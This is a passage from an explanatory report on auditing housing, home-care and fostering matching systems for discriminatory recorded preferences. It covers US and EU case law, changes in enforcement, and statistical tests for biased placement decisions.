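None of these studies involved a learning system, but we can calculate what such a system would learn from the resulting leases. Suppose every apartment has two equally suitable candidates, one native and one foreign. One landlord in five asks for natives only and gets them, and the rest choose without regard to origin. Foreign candidates then get half of the other landlords' leases, or 40% of all leases. A conditional logit model trained on these leases learns a weight of about −0.41 for being foreign (the natural logarithm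 of 40/60). If the agency ranks candidates by the model's score, the native candidate will come first for every landlord, including the 80% who didn't ask for one.

The agency could solve this by removing the leases of landlords who made such a request, but only if somebody wrote the request down.

### Hosts' decisions on Airbnb

Airbnb is the only case here in which a learning system certainly uses landlords' decisions. Some listings use Instant Book, which confirms reservations automatically. For the others, the host accepts or rejects each request.

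*Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a ranking model that Airbnb put into use. For each listing in a guest's search results, the model estimates the chances of six steps towards a stay, from a click to the host's acceptance to a booking that nobody cancels. It separately estimates the chances of three failures: a rejection, a cancellation by the host and a cancellation by the guest. The final score is a weighted sum of these estimates. The model is trained to rank a listing that led to a rejection below one that the guest never clicked.

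This makes commercial sense, since a rejected guest has to start again. Tan and colleagues don't discuss race, and the effect could be to reduce discrimination or increase it. If the estimated chance of rejection depends only on the listing, hosts who turn many people away will rank lower for everyone, so they lose bookings by discriminating. If it also depends on the guest, the model could learn which hosts reject guests of a certain kind, and show those guests fewer of those hosts' listings.

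The model does receive information about the guest. Tan and colleagues found that its estimates of failure barely changed with the number of searches a guest had made or the time left before the trip. They suspect that the listing's features have much more influence. That points towards the first possibility, but neither the number of searches nor the time left is an obvious proxy for race. An auditor would need to change something like the guest's name or home neighbourhood, if the model uses either, and see whether the ranking changes.

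#### The racial gap in bookings

Airbnb measures racial gaps in the United States through a programme called Project Lighthouse. Its main measure is the booking success rate, the share of reservation attempts that end in a confirmed booking. Fortune (2022) reported that the first results came from a random sample of 750,000 requests made in 2021, and that the company judged guests' race from their first names and profile photos. That is a sensible choice for studying hosts, who react to the race they perceive. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) has the latest published figures:

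| Guests perceived as | Success rate in 2021 | Success rate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The gap in booking success almost halved between 2021 and 2023, but the relative difference in failure rates shrank less. Guests perceived as Black failed to get their booking 46% more often than white guests in 2021 and 37% more often in 2023.

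The success rate includes Instant Book, where the host doesn't review each request, so the gap in hosts' own decisions could be larger. The improvement may have little to do with hosts becoming less biased. Airbnb attributes it partly to opening Instant Book to more guests and to making pending requests more prominent, so that hosts left fewer unanswered. These changes are good because they reduce the opportunity to discriminate, but a host who discriminated in 2021 may have the same preferences today.

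Reviews can reflect hosts' past decisions, because a guest whom hosts often reject has fewer stays and so fewer chances to earn a review. Airbnb found that guests with reviews are more likely to succeed in booking, and that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have any reviews. The company now lets people who travel on someone else's booking receive reviews too. It also asks hosts for more specific reasons when they decline a request, which gives auditors another record to check.

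The success rate has a more serious weakness as a test of the ranking, because it counts only what happens after a guest clicks "Reserve". Suppose Black guests send 80 requests to hosts who accept 95% of them and 20 to hosts who accept 60%. They get 88 bookings (76 plus 12), a success rate of 88%. If the ranking then hides the second group of hosts from them and all 100 requests go to the first group, the rate rises to 95%, even though no host accepts a larger share of their requests and they have fewer homes to choose from.

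There is no evidence that this happened at Airbnb. Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024) says the company doesn't associate perceived race with individual accounts, so the ranking presumably can't use that information directly. But any company that ranks listings by the chance of acceptance should compare both what different groups see for the same search and how often their requests succeed.

### Housing for homeless people in Los Angeles

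Public housing programmes can't give everyone a home, so they have to decide who comes first. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes how Los Angeles does this. Los Angeles County had more than 75,000 homeless people in January 2024 and 22,266 units of permanent housing, most of them already occupied.

For years, staff used a survey called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). Its 35 questions cover a person's housing history, risks, daily life and health, and produce a score from 0 to 17. A score of 8 or more put someone in line for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with help from a case manager. People with higher scores had priority. Staff called matchers then paired people with units, taking into account the score, what the case worker told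 them and each unit's rules. For example, some units were only for veterans.

White clients tended to score higher than non-White clients, and the survey did not measure vulnerability accurately. Its creators had never meant it for matching people to housing. This kind of bias could arise even if no staff member preferred White clients. For instance, people in one group might be less willing to tell a stranger about illness or drug use, and would then score lower for the same problems.

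Staff can still affect the score because they often conduct the survey. Policymakers told Johnston and colleagues that newer case managers might lack training in it, and that some answers were "fluffed up" to help a client get housing. An auditor could compare average scores by race across case managers with similar clients. A racial gap among nearly all the case managers would suggest a problem with the form, while a gap among only a few would suggest a problem with how those employees conduct the survey.

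Placement rates alone would not have revealed the problem. A committee of the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which runs the system, found that Black clients received permanent supportive housing at rates equal to or higher than those of other racial groups, but returned to homelessness at much higher rates. Matchers may have compensated for the low scores, or Black clients may have had greater needs than the form recorded. An auditor would need the scores, placements and later outcomes to distinguish between these explanations.

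#### What replaced the old ranking

Johnston and colleagues report that the authority now uses a revised version of the survey, meant to assess vulnerability more accurately, and treats the score as one condition of eligibility instead of using it to set people's place in the queue. Since July 2024, the authority has also matched people to permanent supportive housing centrally. Matchers in eight separate regions used to do this.

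Using the score only for eligibility limits the damage from a biased form. Suppose the form gives everyone in one group a point too few. If the score sets the order of a queue, each of them falls behind equally vulnerable people from other groups. If it only sets a cut-off at 8, the error excludes only those who should have scored exactly 8. But there are still far more eligible people than homes, so there has to be another way to decide who goes first. If staff use their own judgement, their preferences may have more influence than they would in a queue ordered by score.

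#### Thirteen policymakers on AI matching

No learning system in the study makes these matches. Johnston and colleagues asked 13 people who influence the authority's policies whether one should, and showed them an algorithm trained on historical records from Los Angeles. Two of the study's authors had helped develop the algorithm, which assigns each client to a queue for a type of help, such as short-term rent assistance or permanent supportive housing, to maximise the number of people who leave homelessness.

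One version of the algorithm gives every racial group the same rate of permanent supportive housing, and the second gives every group the same rate of leaving homelessness. A system can rarely do both. Each version was expected to help about 300 more people leave homelessness than the old policy. The policymakers liked these gains but disagreed about which version was fairer. One worried that the second version would learn from years in which some groups had received little. Another objected to equal housing rates because not everyone needs permanent supportive housing.

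Ten of the 13 interviewees began with mixed feelings about AI matching, and one was against it throughout. Nobody liked the idea less by the end, though most wanted people to stay involved in the decisions. The interviewer was an AI expert who had just presented the algorithm's benefits, so the favourable reaction is weak evidence that the authority should adopt it.

Their knowledge of the records is more useful to an auditor. One policymaker said that if a politician called about a particular client, staff had to house that client whatever the score. Unless somebody notes the call, a model will treat the placement as an ordinary good match. Another said that staff record a client as housed but often don't find out whether the placement was good, so a model has few reliable outcomes to learn from. A third pointed out that street outreach reaches Hispanic people less often than their share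 of the homeless population would suggest. Some homeless Hispanic people may therefore be missing from the data, like the gay couples who never heard about a fostering information session.

One of the policymakers also worried that case managers could treat "a suggestion or a preference" from a system as a rule, because they decide quickly and under stress and may not know the history behind a guideline. The authority could watch for this by recording how often staff depart from recommendations and checking whether that rate falls over time.

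## Deciding which recorded preferences may be used

An auditor who knows where a recorded preference came from still has to decide whether the matching system may act on it. Four questions settle most fields:

1. Whose preference is it?
2. Did that person volunteer it, or did a form or an employee prompt it?
3. What need does it serve?
4. Does the law allow the agency to act on it?

A preference that came from staff fails the first question. The agency should remove it from the matching data and keep a copy for the audit. If nobody knows where an entry came from, staff should ask the client and treat the field as blank until the client answers.

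A prompted answer can be good. "Would you mind a man helping you wash?" is a considerate question, as long as staff ask every client and accept "I don't mind". The third question often leads to a narrower entry than the one on file, such as "speaks Polish" instead of "Polish". The answer to the fourth can override the earlier answers, because a client may sincerely want something the agency isn't allowed to provide.

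| Recorded preference | Whose is it? | What need does it serve? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman asks for a female carer for washing | The client's | Bodily privacy | Use it for visits that include washing |
| A client refuses Black carers | The client's | None that the law accepts | Don't use it |
| A coordinator assumes that families want heterosexual carers | The coordinator's | None | Don't use it |
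| A child would benefit from a carer of the same culture | Often a social worker's, about the child | Language, religion, contact with relatives | Record the specific need, not a race |

A preference that passes all four questions still applies only to the client who expressed it. If one client asks for a woman, that does not justify ranking men lower for a family that left the field blank.

### A woman who asks for a female carer for washing

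Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from assigning work by sex unless sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning a requirement reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. Several courts have applied this exception to intimate care. In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared a patient's wish for a carer of the same sex to separate restrooms and dressing rooms.

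There is a strong argument for honouring a wish for a female carer, because someone who needs help to wash has to undress in front of a carer several times a week and can't avoid it by going elsewhere. The argument against is that men lose work through no fault of their own, in an occupation where they may already be at a disadvantage.

Tying the preference to the task largely satisfies both. In the invented home-care agency, 450 of 2,000 families asked for a woman. Suppose only 150 of those requests involve washing. Men lose access to 450 requests if the agency applies the preference to every task, but to only 150 if the preference covers only washing. Some clients who would have preferred a woman will then get a man for shopping and cooking. The law gives the agency less freedom to accommodate them, because the exception is based on privacy. *Chaney* cites a 1981 ruling that rejected customer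 preference as a defence for sex discrimination.

A preference field that holds only "female" can't support this distinction. The agency needs a second field for the task.

### A client who refuses Black carers

Brenda Chaney was a Black nursing assistant at Plainfield, an Indiana nursing home. Her daily assignment sheet listed the residents in her unit and their needs, and included the note "Prefers No Black CNAs" (certified nursing assistants) next to one woman's name. Chaney once found this woman on the floor, too weak to stand, and had to search the building for a white colleague to help the resident.

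Plainfield, a nursing home, had serious arguments for following residents' racial preferences about staff. It was the residents' permanent home, and Indiana's rules gave them a right to choose their care providers. Plainfield also feared that if it ignored these preferences, residents would abuse its Black staff and it would be liable for the harassment.

The Seventh Circuit rejected these arguments. The occupational exception never covers race, and the privacy interest in not undressing before the opposite sex has no racial equivalent. The court read Indiana law as requiring, at most, that the home admit a white aide whom the resident hired at her own expense. If Indiana law had required the home's policy, federal law would have overridden it. The court held that the policy created a hostile workplace and sent the case back to the lower court, which had ruled for Plainfield without a trial.

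The court also listed alternatives. The home could have told new residents about its non-discrimination policy and had them agree in writing, tried to change the resident's behaviour, or assigned staff by race-neutral criteria that reduced the risk of conflict. It could also have told all its employees that they could ask for protection from residents who harassed them.

If carers may decline a hostile client, the agency should record a refusal as the carer's choice, not as the client's preference. Black carers will probably decline this client more often, so the client's past placements may still be mostly with white carers. A model trained on these placements could learn the pattern that the agency refused to enforce, so the agency should exclude them from the training data.

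#### The Four Seasons settlement

The same problem arises in home care. EEOC (2023) announced a lawsuit accusing Four Seasons, a Brooklyn agency, of routinely removing Black and Hispanic aides at clients' request. According to the lawsuit, the agency moved those aides to other clients, and aides it could not reassign lost their jobs.

The case, *EEOC v. ACARE*, ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the accusation. According to the EEOC's *Four Seasons Licensed Home Care Agency to Pay $400,000* (2024), the money went to the affected aides, and the agency had to train its managers, update its policies and report complaints. An injunction bars it from assigning aides based on clients' preferences about race or national origin. Software that merely lowered Black aides' scores for certain clients would probably break such an order too, since the preference would still influence who got the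 work.

An agency that only introduces workers to employers can't leave the responsibility to its clients. The EEOC's *CM-631*, a chapter of its compliance manual, explains that Title VII has separate rules for employment agencies. The term covers anyone who regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, whether or not they are paid for it. Newspapers that only print job adverts aren't covered, but a platform that ranks carers for each family does more than that. The manual leaves open whether an agency is liable when its client has fewer than fifteen employees, which matters for services whose carers work directly for a family.

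#### Client wishes in EU law

The European Court of Justice's *Bougnaoui and ADDH* (2017) is the main EU ruling on client wishes. Asma Bougnaoui was a design engineer at Micropole, a French IT consultancy. After she worked at a client's site, the client complained that her Islamic headscarf had upset some of its staff and asked for "no veil next time". Micropole asked her to take it off when she visited clients, and dismissed her when she refused.

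EU law allows a difference in treatment if a characteristic is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement". The court held that the nature or context of the work must objectively require the characteristic, and that an employer's willingness to go along with a client's wishes does not count.

Under the ruling, a general rule at Micropole against visible political, philosophical and religious signs might still be lawful, even if it put Muslim women at a disadvantage. The company would have to show that the rule served a legitimate aim, such as neutrality towards customers, by appropriate and necessary means. The French courts had to establish whether such a rule existed.

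The directive in *Bougnaoui* covers religion, belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, while other directives cover race and sex. If courts apply the same reasoning to sex, the woman who wants help with washing has a good case because of what washing involves, not simply because she asked. This is another reason to store the task with the preference.

### A coordinator who assumes families want heterosexual carers

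No client has asked for anything here, so there is no client interest to weigh against the carer's. The coordinator may believe the assumption protects gay carers from awkward visits, but those carers also lose work because of it, and they had no say in it.

In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that firing someone for being gay is sex discrimination under Title VII. The EEOC has since withdrawn its guidance on workplace harassment. WBHM's *Trump’s EEOC strikes harassment guidance amid debate over transgender protections* reports that a Texas court had already struck down the part about sexual orientation and gender identity. Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the statute, and the EEOC's chair said the discrimination laws and Supreme Court precedent remained in place.

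If a client did say that she didn't want a lesbian to wash her, she could argue that she has the same privacy interest as a woman who refuses a man. But the cases that *Chaney* cites concern a carer's sex, and an agency could act on her preference only by asking its carers about their sexuality or guessing. In the EU, the agency would also have to show that the work itself required a heterosexual carer, which is hard to imagine.

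### Religious agencies and same-sex couples

Fostering is different because foster parents are usually not employees and some agencies openly refuse same-sex couples on religious grounds. That refusal is agency policy, so the auditor has to ask whether the law protects it.

In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Catholic Social Services, an agency that would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents. Philadelphia had stopped sending children to the agency and demanded that it certify such couples. The city's standard contract let an official grant exceptions to the ban on discrimination, so the Court held that the city needed a compelling reason to refuse the agency an exception, and that it didn't have one.

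The decision didn't create a general right for religious agencies to turn couples away, and a city whose contracts allow no exceptions might win.

English courts reached the opposite result on different law. Cornerstone, a fostering agency in north-east England, accepted only evangelical Christian carers and required them to refrain from "homosexual behaviour". Ofsted, the inspectorate, told it to change its policy. In 2020 the High Court ruled that Cornerstone could restrict itself to evangelical Christians but could not exclude gay and lesbian ones. The Court of Appeal rejected Cornerstone's appeal in 2021. The Equality Act gives religious organisations some freedom to discriminate by sexual orientation, but not when they provide a service for a public authority under contract, as Cornerstone did for local councils.

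Some US states, including Texas and Tennessee, have laws protecting agencies that decline placements on religious grounds, while California bans discrimination by sexual orientation in foster care.

The best argument for the religious agencies is that if certifying a couple means endorsing their relationship, an agency that can't do so in good conscience may close, and children may lose its foster families. In Philadelphia, no same-sex couple had ever applied to Catholic Social Services, and more than twenty other agencies were available.

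On the other side, these agencies do public work, often with public money, and a refusal may put a couple off fostering altogether, which also harms children. Inman's study of same-sex marriage found that children became more likely to live with a family after legalisation. Referring the couple to another agency also helps less in a rural area with only one or two agencies than in Philadelphia.

A state that trains one matching system on placements from several agencies should keep a religious agency's policy from affecting the other agencies' matches, just as a letting agency should keep one landlord's request from affecting other landlords' matches. The state should enter the policy as an eligibility rule for that agency alone and leave the agency's refusals out of the shared training data.

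### A child who would benefit from a carer of the same culture

A child in care may lose a language, a religion and daily contact with relatives at once. *Racial Matching in Foster Care Placements and Subsequent Placement Stability* (LaBrenz, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which Black children described discomfort in white foster homes and foster parents were unsure how to deal with racism against the child. These needs are the child's, even if a social worker records them.

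The opposing concern is that children of colour may wait longer if agencies hold out for a foster family of the same race, because too few such families are available. Adults who could have given these children a home also lose the chance because of their race.

Congress gave priority to this second concern. The Multiethnic Placement Act of 1994 and its 1996 amendment prohibit federally funded agencies from using race, colour or national origin to deny anyone the opportunity to foster or adopt, or to delay or deny a child's placement. The Act still requires states to recruit foster and adoptive families who reflect the diversity of the children in care. Federal guidance has allowed agencies to consider race only in exceptional cases, based on an individual child's needs.

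Under the guidance, an agency may respect prospective parents' choices about the race of the child they will accept, but may not honour a birth parent's request for foster parents of a particular race. The race field at the Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange therefore records a preference that the agency may consider. It is harder to defend a scoring rule that ranks a family who wants only white children above a family open to any child.

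Native American children come under a separate law, the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978, which gives preference to relatives, members of the child's tribe and other Native families. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2023 without deciding whether the preferences amount to racial discrimination. In England, councils must give due consideration to the religion, racial origin, culture and language of a child in care, although Parliament removed a similar duty for adoption in 2014.

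#### Do same-race placements last longer?

LaBrenz and colleagues used federal records to study 36,191 children who entered foster care in fiscal year 2015 and went to live with a family they weren't related to. A placement counted as matched if at least one foster parent had the same recorded race or ethnicity as the child. The researchers followed the children through 2019 to see whether they moved.

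After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated a 62% chance that a child in an unmatched home would stay there. Matching raised that chance by 5 percentage points. Almost 90% of white children had the opportunity for a match, but fewer than 10% of Hispanic children did.

The 5-point average is weak support for matching children of colour by race. White children were less likely than other children to have a stable placement in unmatched homes, but slightly more likely in matched homes. The benefit of matching was therefore larger for white children, who made up 59% of the sample. The average could be positive even if matching did little for children of colour, the group people usually have in mind when they argue for it.

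The study also excluded multiracial children, and it missed the earliest breakdowns because it left out children who moved before the end of the first fiscal year. Social workers didn't assign matches at random, and the adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded. How long a placement lasts is also an imperfect measure of how good it is, since some moves are good for a child and some unhappy placements last.

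Race is also a crude measure of culture. A Somali Muslim child and a Black Baptist family in Georgia would match on race, while a white foster mother who speaks Somali would not. An agency can instead record the child's language and religion, the food and hair care the child needs, and how far the home is from relatives. Any family that can meet these needs should get credit. Staff should still check that each need is real for that child, because attaching a standard list to every Black child would make culture a proxy for race.

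### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

A matching system may still be unlawful after the forbidden field is removed, because it may use something that stands in for that field. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, where someone is treated worse on grounds of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, but this defence is generally not available for direct discrimination.

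Most legal writing on algorithms treats the use of proxies as indirect discrimination, but Weerts and colleagues argue that using some proxies is direct discrimination. They propose that it is direct when the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the protected attribute and its use significantly influences the person's worse result, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

Pregnancy is the classic example of something inextricably linked to sex. Marriage has the same kind of link to sexual orientation in a country where same-sex couples can't marry. In a British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people over the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule didn't mention sex, but men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age got in free.

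Courts haven't settled how closely a criterion must be linked to a protected attribute. British judges have required that everyone the criterion disadvantages belong to the protected group, while the European court has sometimes accepted less. Weerts and colleagues think the cases share the idea that the person would not have met the criterion "but for" the protected attribute, which would mean that a strong correlation alone is not enough.

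They illustrate the difference with US census data. The people recorded as "husband" were 19,715 men and one woman, and those recorded as "wife" were 2,328 women and three men. These entries are almost certainly inextricable from sex, since the words refer to it. All 23 people from Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but the European court has ruled that someone's country of birth doesn't establish their ethnic origin.

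On this reasoning, a fostering system that gave a lower score to "two adults, both male, couple" would probably discriminate directly by sexual orientation, if EU law covers the placement. The home-care model that gives former builders lower scores probably discriminates indirectly by sex, because some builders are women and most men have never been builders. The agency would have to justify the weight, and a coordinator's preference for women is very unlikely to count as a legitimate aim.

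Several fields together can also form an inextricable link. The name of a person's school may reveal little about their sex, for example, but combined with the dates they attended, it shows that they are male if the school did not yet admit girls. No court has yet decided how complicated a combination it would accept. Weerts and colleagues warn that a system that passes their tests could still discriminate directly in another way. A human decision, for example, is direct discrimination if a protected attribute influenced the decision-maker's thinking, even unconsciously. Coordinators' past choices could meet that description, but the law on models that imitate such choices is undeveloped.

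### What the authorities enforce in December 2026

US law has no close equivalent to this broad idea of direct discrimination. Unless someone chose a proxy deliberately, a person harmed by it usually has to rely on disparate impact law, which the federal government has largely stopped enforcing.

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, tells all federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The results differ by sector:

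| Sector | Federal position on disparate impact | Can individuals still sue over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The EEOC has closed its investigations | Yes, under Title VII |
| Housing | Low priority under the executive order | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Federally funded services | Departments are removing their rules | Generally not under federal race discrimination law |

In employment, the EEOC told its field offices to close every disparate-impact investigation by September 30, 2025, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). People whose cases it closed got a letter that allowed them to sue on their own. One of them, a former Amazon driver, sued the EEOC for dropping her case. A Justice Department opinion from June 2026, quoted by FindLaw, says the long-standing federal guidelines on disparate impact "embrace an unconstitutional reading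 of Title VII". Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its guidelines.

None of this repeals the disparate-impact provision that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and private cases such as *Mobley v. Workday* are continuing. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can also bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

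The law has changed most for federally funded services. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in these programmes, but its disparate-impact rules came from government departments, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue under them. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its rule, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports. The health department, which funds much foster care and home care, has issued a final rule doing the same, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Without those rules, if a publicly funded matching system disadvantages a family by race, the family may have no federal remedy unless it can show that the discrimination was intentional.

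An agency still has reason to change its model, because the executive order doesn't affect the law on intentional discrimination. Sending white aides because a client asked for them is intentional discrimination, and so is passing over a man because he is a man, which the invented agency's coordinators may have done. If the agency learns that its model reproduces this preference and keeps using the model, a plaintiff could cite that as evidence of intent.

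#### State laws

States can also enforce civil rights law on their own. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to do so in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

Some states and cities also have rules on AI in employment. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, so a company there should check which version is in force.

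These laws mostly concern employment. A recruitment platform has to follow them, and a home-care agency may have to, but the laws offer little protection to a couple who want to foster.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements, such as checking training data for bias, for "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and allocating work by personal traits, so it probably covers software that matches carers with clients. A roommate-matching site doesn't clearly fit any category on the list.

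The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date of the requirements for these systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2, 2028. A system already in use before the 2027 date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private agency could therefore run an old matching system for years without meeting the new requirements, though ordinary discrimination law already applies to it.

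The same regulation removes one obstacle for auditors. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and sexual orientation (though not sex), which makes it hard to check whether a system treats gay carers worse. A new article lets both developers and users of AI systems process such data to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must record why they needed the data, limit who can see it, share it with no one else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

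## Testing the records before training

An agency can test its records for staff preferences before it trains a model on them. It first needs a file that lists, for each past request, what the family asked for, which carers were eligible and whom the coordinator chose.

### Counting the no-request cases

The auditor first excludes every request in which the family stated a preference about the carer's gender. If a coordinator entered "female" without asking the family, the auditor keeps the request. At the invented home-care agency, this leaves 1,500 of the 2,000 requests.

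The auditor works out men's share of the eligible carers for each request, then adds up the shares to get the number of men coordinators would choose on average if they ignored gender. A request with one man among five eligible carers adds 0.2, and one with two men among four adds 0.5. All 1,500 requests at this agency had one man among five, so the total is 300, but coordinators chose 120 men.

A small gap could be due to chance, so the auditor compares the gap with the standard deviation, which measures how far a count typically strays from its average by chance. For n independent choices with probability p, the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). Here that is √(1,500 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 15.5. (If men's share varies between requests, the auditor adds up p(1 − p) for each request and takes the square root of the total.) The shortfall of 180 men is about 11.6 standard deviations. Chance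 produces a gap of more than three standard deviations only about once in 370 times, so it can't explain this shortfall.

The formula assumes that the choices are independent, but coordinators often send a family the same carer again. If the 1,500 requests came from 300 families with five requests each, and every family kept its first carer, coordinators made only 300 real choices. They chose a man in 24 of them, when the average would be 60, a gap of about 5.2 standard deviations. That is still far too large to be luck, but at a smaller agency this correction could make a clear result doubtful. Counting only each family's first placement avoids the problem.

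The auditor needs the list of carers who were eligible on the day of the request, since today's staff list would leave out men who quit because they got too little work. If the agency records offers, the auditor should count them as well as placements, because some of the men who weren't placed may have turned the work down.

In a large file, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so the auditor should also report the selection-rate ratio, which is 0.35 here. The US "four-fifths rule" treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to report similar ratios (*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, 2026).

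### Comparing coordinators

Three coordinators handled 500 of these cases each. If they had ignored gender, each would have placed about 100 men, with a standard deviation of about 8.9.

| Coordinator | Men placed | Gap from 100, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1.1 |
| B | 20 | 8.9 |
| C | 10 | 10.1 |

Coordinator A's result is within the range expected by chance, while B and C account for 170 of the 180 missing men. A may still not be neutral, because with 500 cases, A's long-run rate of choosing men could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 21%, and 15% would be a quarter below an even share.

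The comparison is fair only if the coordinators handle similar cases. If the agency gives C all its most demanding clients, the clients may explain part of the difference. A rota that assigns requests to whoever is free comes close to random assignment, which makes the comparison much stronger. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) describes several tests that compare decision-makers and notes that one well-known version can detect only relative differences. If all three coordinators had placed 40 men, comparing them with each other would have shown no difference, so the auditor also needs the comparison with 100.

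At an agency with 40 coordinators, about two would be more than two standard deviations from the average by luck alone. Before accusing anyone, the auditor should use a stricter cut-off, such as three, or repeat the test on new cases.

### Adding controls

Real carers, unlike the invented ones, differ in how suitable they are. Men might live further from clients or lack a certificate that many clients need. The auditor can add skills, distance and available hours to the conditional logit model and see how the weight on gender changes. If it moves from −1.06 to nearly 0, those differences explain the gap.

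The records may leave out a factor that affected placements, which would cause omitted-variable bias. The auditor can estimate how large that factor would have to be to explain the gap between men and women. Suppose some men were unsuitable for a reason nobody recorded, all the women were suitable, and coordinators otherwise ignored gender. For men to get only 120 placements, 60% of them would have to be unsuitable. A manager who believes there was such a reason should be able to say what it was.

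The opposite mistake is to control for something that is itself biased. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement kept out many Black employees and had little to do with the work. Controlling for diplomas would have made the racial gap look smaller by removing the part that the unjustified rule caused.

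The home-care agency could make the same mistake with its "good fit" ratings. Suppose coordinators rated each eligible carer before choosing:

| | Times eligible | Rated "good fit" | Chosen | Chosen, as a share of those rated "good fit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,500 | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Women | 6,000 | 3,450 | 1,380 | 40% |

Coordinators gave the rating to 20% of the men and 57.5% of the women, so the preference entered when they assigned ratings. Controlling for the rating hides this bias, because men and women with the same rating have the same chance.

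A good control is one that the coordinators didn't influence, such as, usually, a certificate from an outside body or a distance calculated from addresses. Ratings, past placements and notes about "reliability" are poor controls because coordinators influence them. Available hours are a doubtful control, because a man who gets little work from the agency may take a second job and then have fewer hours to offer. The auditor can run the analysis with and without doubtful controls and report both results.

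Jung and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing controls one by one. The auditor uses all the available information to estimate each person's chance of a good outcome, then compares people with the same estimated chance. This way, a biased rating counts only as far as it predicts the outcome. Finally, the auditor tests how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn the result.

Applied to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, this method showed that police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon. The gaps were substantially larger than those from an ordinary regression that controlled for everything in the data.

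In home care, the outcome could be whether a placement lasts six months. But the estimate for men would be based on only 120 placements, and any bias in how placements end would also bias the estimate.

### Checking how the chosen carers did

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how well the people chosen from each group did. It relies on the same effect as bias reversal. If coordinators hold men to a higher standard, the few men they place should do better than the women they place.

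The test is attractive because the auditor doesn't need to know everything the coordinators knew, but it can find discrimination where there is none. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Its white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and its Black applicants either a 99% or a 50% chance. Black borrowers will repay more often, 99% against 95%, so the test would suggest that the bank held them to a higher standard, even though it used the same threshold for everyone. This happens because the test compares average repayment among people who got loans, and that average can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same.

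Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* and found that infra-marginality can make outcome tests misleading. In Gaebler and Goel's simulations, the test often pointed to discrimination against the group that decision-makers had favoured.

Gaebler and Goel suggest comparing both selection rates and the outcomes of those chosen. They prove that if a group is chosen less often and its chosen members do better, decision-makers held it to a higher standard. The proof assumes that when all candidates are ordered from the lowest to the highest chance of success, as the decision-makers saw it, the group's share of candidates either rises throughout or falls throughout.

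Under that condition, one group is stronger across the board. If staff held both groups to a single standard, they would choose members of the stronger group more often, and those chosen would also do better. So if one group is chosen less often but its chosen members do better, staff must have held the groups to different standards.

The condition can fail when one group is much easier to judge than the other. In Gaebler and Goel's example, a bank uses the same 50% cut-off for two groups but can tell good and bad risks apart more easily in one of them. It lends to 38% of that group, of whom 67% repay, and to 50% of the other, of whom 62% repay, so the combined test would wrongly find discrimination. However, they found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and policing.

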